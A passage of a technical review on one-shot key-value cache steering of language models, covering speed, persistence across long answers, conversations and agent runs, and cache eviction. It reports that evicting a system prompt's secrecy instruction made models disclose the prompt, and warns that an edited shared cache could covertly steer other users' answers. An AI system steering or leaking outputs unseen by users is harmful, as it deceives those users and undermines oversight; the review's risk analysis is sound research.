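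Editing the cache can also make a model lose facts from the user's prompt, because the entries hold those facts as well as whatever the operator wants to change. Both strong added vectors and suppressed values had this effect. A vector added only to generated tokens leaves the prompt's entries unchanged, though it can still change how the model uses them. If a task depends on names and numbers in the prompt, it isn't safe to assume that a single cache edit does less damage than steering at every token. Testing this would require comparing recall under both methods at the same level of control, which none of these studies does.

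### Cost

A one-shot edit adds no work during decoding, which is consistent with the measured speeds. On one H100 GPU, Belitsky and colleagues measured about 10 milliseconds per token both with cache steering and with no intervention, compared with about 15 for CAA. The gap was wider when they processed 16 requests at once. They averaged three runs on 100 ARC-Challenge questions and excluded the time spent processing the prompt.

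The 50% increase probably comes more from the software than from CAA itself. Adding a vector to one layer takes a few thousand additions per token, while a model with a billion parameters performs roughly two billion operations per token. Belitsky and colleagues used a general Python library for CAA, and interrupting the model at each step to run extra code can easily take longer than the addition. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* describes additive steering as having no overhead during generation. In well-optimised software the difference in speed should be close to zero, though the cache edit is still more practical in that the operator can make it once and then use ordinary decoding code.

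Time per answer depends on the answer's length as well as the time per token. Cache steering lengthened the small Llama's average answer from 122 tokens to 291. At 10 milliseconds per token, that takes 2.9 seconds instead of 1.2. The extra time comes from the reasoning that the edit is supposed to produce, so CAA would also take longer if it worked equally well. For someone choosing between the two methods, answer length will usually matter more than the time that steering adds to each token.

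## How long one edit lasts in long outputs, conversations and agent runs

An edited cache entry stays unchanged until software deletes or recomputes it. Its effect on the text can fade much sooner, as newer tokens take up more of the attention. The effect can also outlast the entry, because the words the model wrote under its influence stay in the transcript. How long an edit lasts therefore depends on both the model and the software around it.

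### Replacing the prompt's entries partway through an answer

One way to test how long a model depends on old cache entries is to overwrite them partway through an answer. In *Probing the Prompt KV Cache*, Bannihatti Kumar, Arivazhagan and colleagues (2026) let a model generate a set number of tokens normally, then overwrite the prompt's keys and values in every layer from a chosen one upwards. The entries for the tokens already generated stay the same, and the model finishes its answer with the altered cache. Each run is a one-shot edit because they overwrite the prompt's entries only once per answer.

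Some runs fill the overwritten slots with zeros. Others use a "blank" cache, computed from a prompt that has the same length and chat-format tokens but repeats the letter "a" in place of the user's words. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues tested four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100 problems each from GSM8K and two sets of Python exercises.

Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, normally solved 90% of the GSM8K problems. With blank entries in the top six layers from the start of the answer, it still solved 88%. Zeros in the same slots cut this to 48%, and zeros in the top nine layers cut it to 1%. In one of those answers, the model wrote "The original cost of the dog" and then repeated "dog" indefinitely.

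Blank entries in the top nine layers did little harm (87%) if the model had written 25 tokens first. With zeros, the model had to write about 170 tokens first to do as well. The 170-token figure is less informative than the 25-token figure because the median answer was only 147 tokens long. More than half the answers would normally be finished by token 170, so overwriting the cache couldn't hurt them.

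Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues conclude that the upper layers need the prompt's form but not its content, and blank entries did better than zeros in all four models. Their claim about form is less certain than their claim about content. A key of zeros gets a score of 0 from every query, so it still takes a share of the attention while its value contributes nothing. Zeroing also wipes out the first few positions, which tend to receive a lot of attention whatever they contain. These abnormal entries might have caused the collapse, rather than the loss of the chat format. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the blank cache doesn't show whether role markers, length, position or particular tokens matter.

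The content clearly matters in the lower layers. For a further test, researchers built 180 coding prompts and overwrote one prompt's cache with another's. In one case, the task was to sort points by distance from the origin using merge sort. After 15 tokens, they replaced the entries from layer 12 upwards with those of a prompt about sorting email addresses by domain using bubble sort. The model had already written a function name about sorting points, but after this single replacement the rest of its answer was a bubble sort that split each item at the "@" sign.

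Recovery took longer when the other prompt came from an unrelated kind of task, such as finding prime numbers. Blank entries did the least harm. A model can evidently work around missing information more easily than wrong information.

### What this means for an edit on a template token

Belitsky and colleagues usually edit a chat-format token, the newline before the assistant's reply. The blank-cache results initially appear to support this choice, since the format is the part of the prompt that the upper layers seem to depend on throughout the answer.

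But the blank cache also replaces the entries of the format tokens. The entries for its final newline were computed from a string of "a"s instead of the user's question, yet in the top six layers they worked almost as well as the originals. So whatever the newline normally stores there about the request is mostly unnecessary. This is a reason to expect the lasting part of an edit to come from lower layers, where the model still uses the content. It also fits with Pustovit's value edits, which nearly failed in the top third of the layers.

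The collapse with zeros also suggests that an edit can be too strong. If later tokens rely on a format token having a normal entry, a very strong edit to that entry could disrupt the whole answer, not just change its style.

These are inferences, because accuracy after a replacement isn't the same as sensitivity to an added vector. A model can do without a piece of information and still respond to it when it is there. The coding test provides slight evidence of this. When Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues also checked whether the program used the requested algorithm, prompts that asked for a different algorithm did damage in higher layers than the ordinary tests had shown.

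The same technique could directly measure how long a cache edit lasts, though nobody seems to have tried this. An experimenter would edit the newline's cache entry, let the model write 25, 50 or 100 tokens, then restore the original entry and measure how much of the change remained. Any remaining change would have to come from the text written in the meantime and its cache entries.

### Measurements at a distance from the edit

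None of the one-shot studies reports how the size of the effect changes with distance from the edit. Belitsky and colleagues, Pustovit, and Zeng and colleagues all score whole answers, which average a few hundred tokens at most, so the direct evidence does not extend to longer outputs. Zhu and Zhu come closest to a long-range test. They found that steering the last prompt token could still change the format of the final answer after the model had worked through a problem, but they did not measure how the effect changed along the way.

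There is good evidence that the cache carries an edit forward to the model's next answer. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) changed the output of one feed-forward network during prefill, then removed the intervention. The next answer changed from 17 to 15, though the edited model's preference for 15 was very slight. Swapping cached entries between the edited and unedited runs showed that values carried about 54% of the effect and keys about 14%. On a second prompt, the same edit had an effect in the expected direction, but the answer stayed at 17. These results don't cover anything beyond the next answer.

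*PatchKV* (2026) measures how the effect of an edit varies with distance, though it edits the text rather than the cache. After an edit in the middle of a long context, it compares the old cached values of later tokens with freshly computed ones. The similarity was 0.68 to 0.75 close to the edit and 0.97 to 0.99 at the far end of the context, and all three models tested showed this pattern. If a cache edit behaves similarly, its traces in later entries should also get fainter with distance. Faint traces could still affect the output, since *PatchKV* also reports that a text edit can affect generation at scattered points well beyond the region where the entries changed most.

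In a small check of longer answers, Sun and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write 150 tokens instead of 50 while they replaced the nurse's cache entries with those of Priya, the anxious bootcamp graduate. They took three samples with entries replaced in the middle layers, three with entries replaced in all layers, and five with the model only prompted to be Priya. Each table cell gives the number of Priya phrases per 100 words, then lexical diversity.

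| Condition | First 40 words | First 80 words | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layers replaced | 16.7 / 0.75 | 12.1 / 0.63 | 11.9 / 0.61 |
| All layers replaced | 28.3 / 0.57 | 26.9 / 0.47 | 26.9 / 0.47 |
| Priya's own prompt | 17.5 / 0.85 | 12.5 / 0.72 | 11.7 / 0.68 |

With the middle layers replaced, the phrases become less frequent at almost exactly the same rate as in Priya's normal speech. The averages imply about 7.5 phrases per 100 words between words 41 and 80 in both cases. Sun and colleagues conclude that the persona persists, with a roughly constant amount of added repetition. But they renew the persona by overwriting the cache at every token, so this doesn't test a single edit.

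### Conversations of up to 24 turns

Liu and colleagues tested their inserted bank in conversations where the user asks for a new style partway through, such as anxious instead of dismissive. They wrote 34 scenarios, each in two versions and at three lengths, for 204 conversations. The request comes at turn 5 of 8, turn 9 of 16 or turn 13 of 24. At that point the bank can change to the new style, while the prompt baseline keeps its original instruction. The user's request is in every model's context, so even an unsteered model may adapt to it.

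GPT-4o-mini scored the replies that followed the request. Alignment is the score for the new style minus the score for the old one, and quality covers usefulness, specificity, relevance and whether a reply is generic. The table gives alignment, then quality. The Qwen3 figures are plain averages over the six style changes.

| Model and length | No steering | Original prompt | CAA | Inserted bank |
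|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 8 turns | 0.45 / 8.6 | 0.43 / 8.5 | 1.00 / 8.4 | 0.75 / 7.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 16 turns | 0.32 / 8.5 | 0.43 / 8.4 | 0.70 / 8.4 | 0.84 / 6.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 24 turns | 0.29 / 8.5 | 0.32 / 8.5 | 0.72 / 8.3 | 0.67 / 6.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8 turns | 1.19 / 7.8 | 1.20 / 7.6 | 1.40 / 7.5 | 1.28 / 7.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 16 turns | 1.37 / 7.6 | 1.43 / 7.4 | 1.83 / 7.2 | 1.83 / 6.9 |
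| Llama 3.1 8B, 24 turns | 0.87 / 7.8 | 0.96 / 7.8 | 1.38 / 7.4 | 1.34 / 7.0 |

The bank's advantage over no steering doesn't shrink as conversations get longer. On Llama it grows from 0.09 at 8 turns to 0.47 at 24. But CAA matches or beats the bank in five of the six rows, and its replies get higher quality ratings in all six.

The detailed results in the appendix contradict the paper's headline result, that the bank achieves the highest alignment on Qwen3. The summary lists alignment at 24 turns as 0.65 for the bank and 0.50 for CAA, and the bank's quality as 7.8. The appendix lists CAA's alignment as about 0.7 and the bank's quality as well below 7. One of the two must be wrong, and until Liu and colleagues correct it, the claim of a clear win on Qwen3 isn't reliable.

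Quality drops most for the hardest changes. When the style went from dismissive to anxious in the 24-turn conversations, the bank reached an alignment of 2.48 but a quality of only 3.98. Writing the new instruction into the prompt gave an alignment of 2.86 and a quality of 6.99, so although anxious replies are presumably less useful in themselves, that explains only part of the drop.

In another test, Liu and colleagues put a long stretch of text in the opposite style before the conversation. Lengthening that text from 8,000 to 24,000 tokens made almost no difference on Llama. Averaged over six styles, persistence of the intended style (out of 10) went from 7.8 to 7.9 with a prompt and stayed at 6.8 with the bank and 6.6 with CAA. Unsteered Llama scored 6.2 at both lengths. On Qwen3, they report that every method weakened as the text grew, but the bank weakened least.

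Neither test shows how long a true one-shot edit would last, because the method reweights the bank at every step, and a single edited token doesn't have that protection. The dialogue scores also average all the turns after the request, so they could hide a decline after a strong start.

### How software discards an edited entry

In the cases described so far, the edited entry stayed in place. It normally does during a single uninterrupted answer, but the surrounding software can remove it at several points in a long conversation.

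An edit is probably most often lost when the user sends a new request. Many chat applications send the whole transcript to the model each time the user writes. If the server runs prefill on that text again, it computes unedited cache entries and the edit is gone. The transcript contains only text, so it has no record of the edit. The model may still continue in the same style because its earlier replies are in the transcript, much as it would if a person had written them.

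Summarising a conversation to save space also removes the edit, because the summary is new text with new cache entries. The summary may not preserve the style of the original replies either. When the oldest messages are cut, the result depends on how the software does it. Running prefill on the remaining text removes every edit, but if the software deletes only the oldest cache entries, an edit lasts until its own position is deleted.

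Servers also evict entries to save memory while they keep the text. Chen, Geh and colleagues (2026), in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, compared five rules for choosing what to evict, on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. The rules would treat an edited entry very differently:

- StreamingLLM keeps the first few tokens and a window of recent ones. An edit to the last prompt token would survive at first, then drop out once the answer outgrew the window.
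- H2O keeps the tokens that have received the most attention in total, and TOVA discards those with the lowest attention. An edit should survive under either for as long as it is doing much, because its effect depends on the same attention.
- K-Norm discards the keys with the greatest length, which tend to receive little attention. Value edits don't change the length of a key. Multiplying keys by 100, as the method DIRECTER does, would make them the first to go.

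SnapKV, the fifth, also selects positions by attention. A rule can select different positions in different layers, so an edit made at every layer might survive in some layers and be lost in others.

Chen and colleagues show that eviction can affect the parts of a prompt unevenly, though they didn't test edited entries. Their system prompt contained an instruction to keep the prompt secret and an instruction about the form of the answer. When the secrecy instruction came first, most eviction rules removed more of its entries, and the models began to reveal the prompt while still following the instruction about form. At very high compression they revealed less again, because too little of the prompt was left to repeat. When the instruction about form came first, the models became worse at following that one instead.

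A simple precaution is to mark positions the server must keep. Chen and colleagues did this for tokens in the secrecy instruction and evicted more of the other tokens to compensate. On Llama 3 this raised a combined score for obedience and secrecy by 0.20 under StreamingLLM, but by only 0.001 under K-Norm. They also tried evicting the same fraction of each instruction. Marking positions suits a single edited token better, because evicting equal fractions could still remove that token. Their experiments compress only the prompt, before the answer begins, so they did not test eviction during a long answer.

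### When an edit outlives its request

An edit can also last too long. As Chen and colleagues note, services typically reuse one system prompt for many queries, so it makes sense to compute its cache once and share it. Suppose the server looks up cache entries by their source text, and an operator edits the system prompt's entry in place for a single user. Because the text hasn't changed, every later request that begins with the same system prompt would use the edited entry. Other users would get steered answers, and nothing in their transcripts would show it.

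The operator can prevent this by copying the shared entries before editing them and storing the copy under a different label. That label also has to cover everything computed after the edit, because the entries of later tokens hold traces of it. If a server restored the edited entry to its original value but kept those later entries, it would pass on a weaker version of the edit. Editing only the end of the user's own message reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because that user's next request may begin with the same text. These risks follow from how shared caches work, but none of the studies of cache edits tests for them.

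### One edit in an agent run

An agent is a model that works on a task in several steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a code runner and reading their output. No published experiment seems to test a one-shot cache edit over an agent run, so the following example is an inference from how such an edit works.

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in a program. The operator edits the key-value cache at the newline before the agent's first reply to make the agent reason more carefully.

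| Point in the run | Edited entry | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes its first thoughts and calls a tool | Present | Strongest, because the reply starts right after the edit |
| The software adds 3,000 tokens of tool output to the same cache | Present | Weaker, because the output competes for attention |
| The model starts its second reply | Present | Possibly much weaker, because a new, unedited newline precedes this reply |
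| The software sends the transcript as a new request, and the server recomputes it | Gone | Only through words and actions so far |
| The server runs short of memory and evicts entries | Depends on the rule | None of its own if the entry goes |
| The software replaces old steps with a summary | Gone | Only through what the summary keeps |
| The agent hands part of the task to a second agent with a fresh prompt | Never there | Only through the instructions it passes on |

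The third row may matter most. If editing the newline before a reply works because the model gathers information about the request there, each new reply adds a token that serves the same purpose. The old newline then loses its special role, even though its edited entry is unchanged. The edit still affects the new token, since the model attends to the edited entry when computing it, but only weakly.

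Eviction is a particular problem for agents. *StepKV* (2026) points out that information from an early step may matter only much later, so its method for compressing agents' caches considers how useful a whole step is as well as how important each token looks. A rule based only on recent attention could drop an edited entry during a long stretch of tool output, just before the model would have attended to it again.

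An agent's actions can make the effect of an edit permanent. If the edit leads the agent to run the tests before changing any code, the test results stay in the transcript and influence every later step. A careless early change to a file would also persist.

The nearest experiment on agents, in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), steers the residual stream rather than the cache. The researchers added a direction associated with a particular action to at most the last 12 tokens of an agent's reasoning, then made the agent choose. It switched to the intended action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random direction of equal length. They had no direction known to work on that model, so the failure may be due to the direction they used. They also measured only the current choice, so the experiment doesn't show how long an effect lasts.

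For a long run, the practical approach is probably to repeat the edit at the newline before each reply, and again whenever the software rebuilds the cache. A run with ten replies would then need about ten edits, far fewer than steering at every token would. Earlier edits would stay in the cache as long as the software kept it, so the operator would have to check that their combined effect didn't grow too strong.
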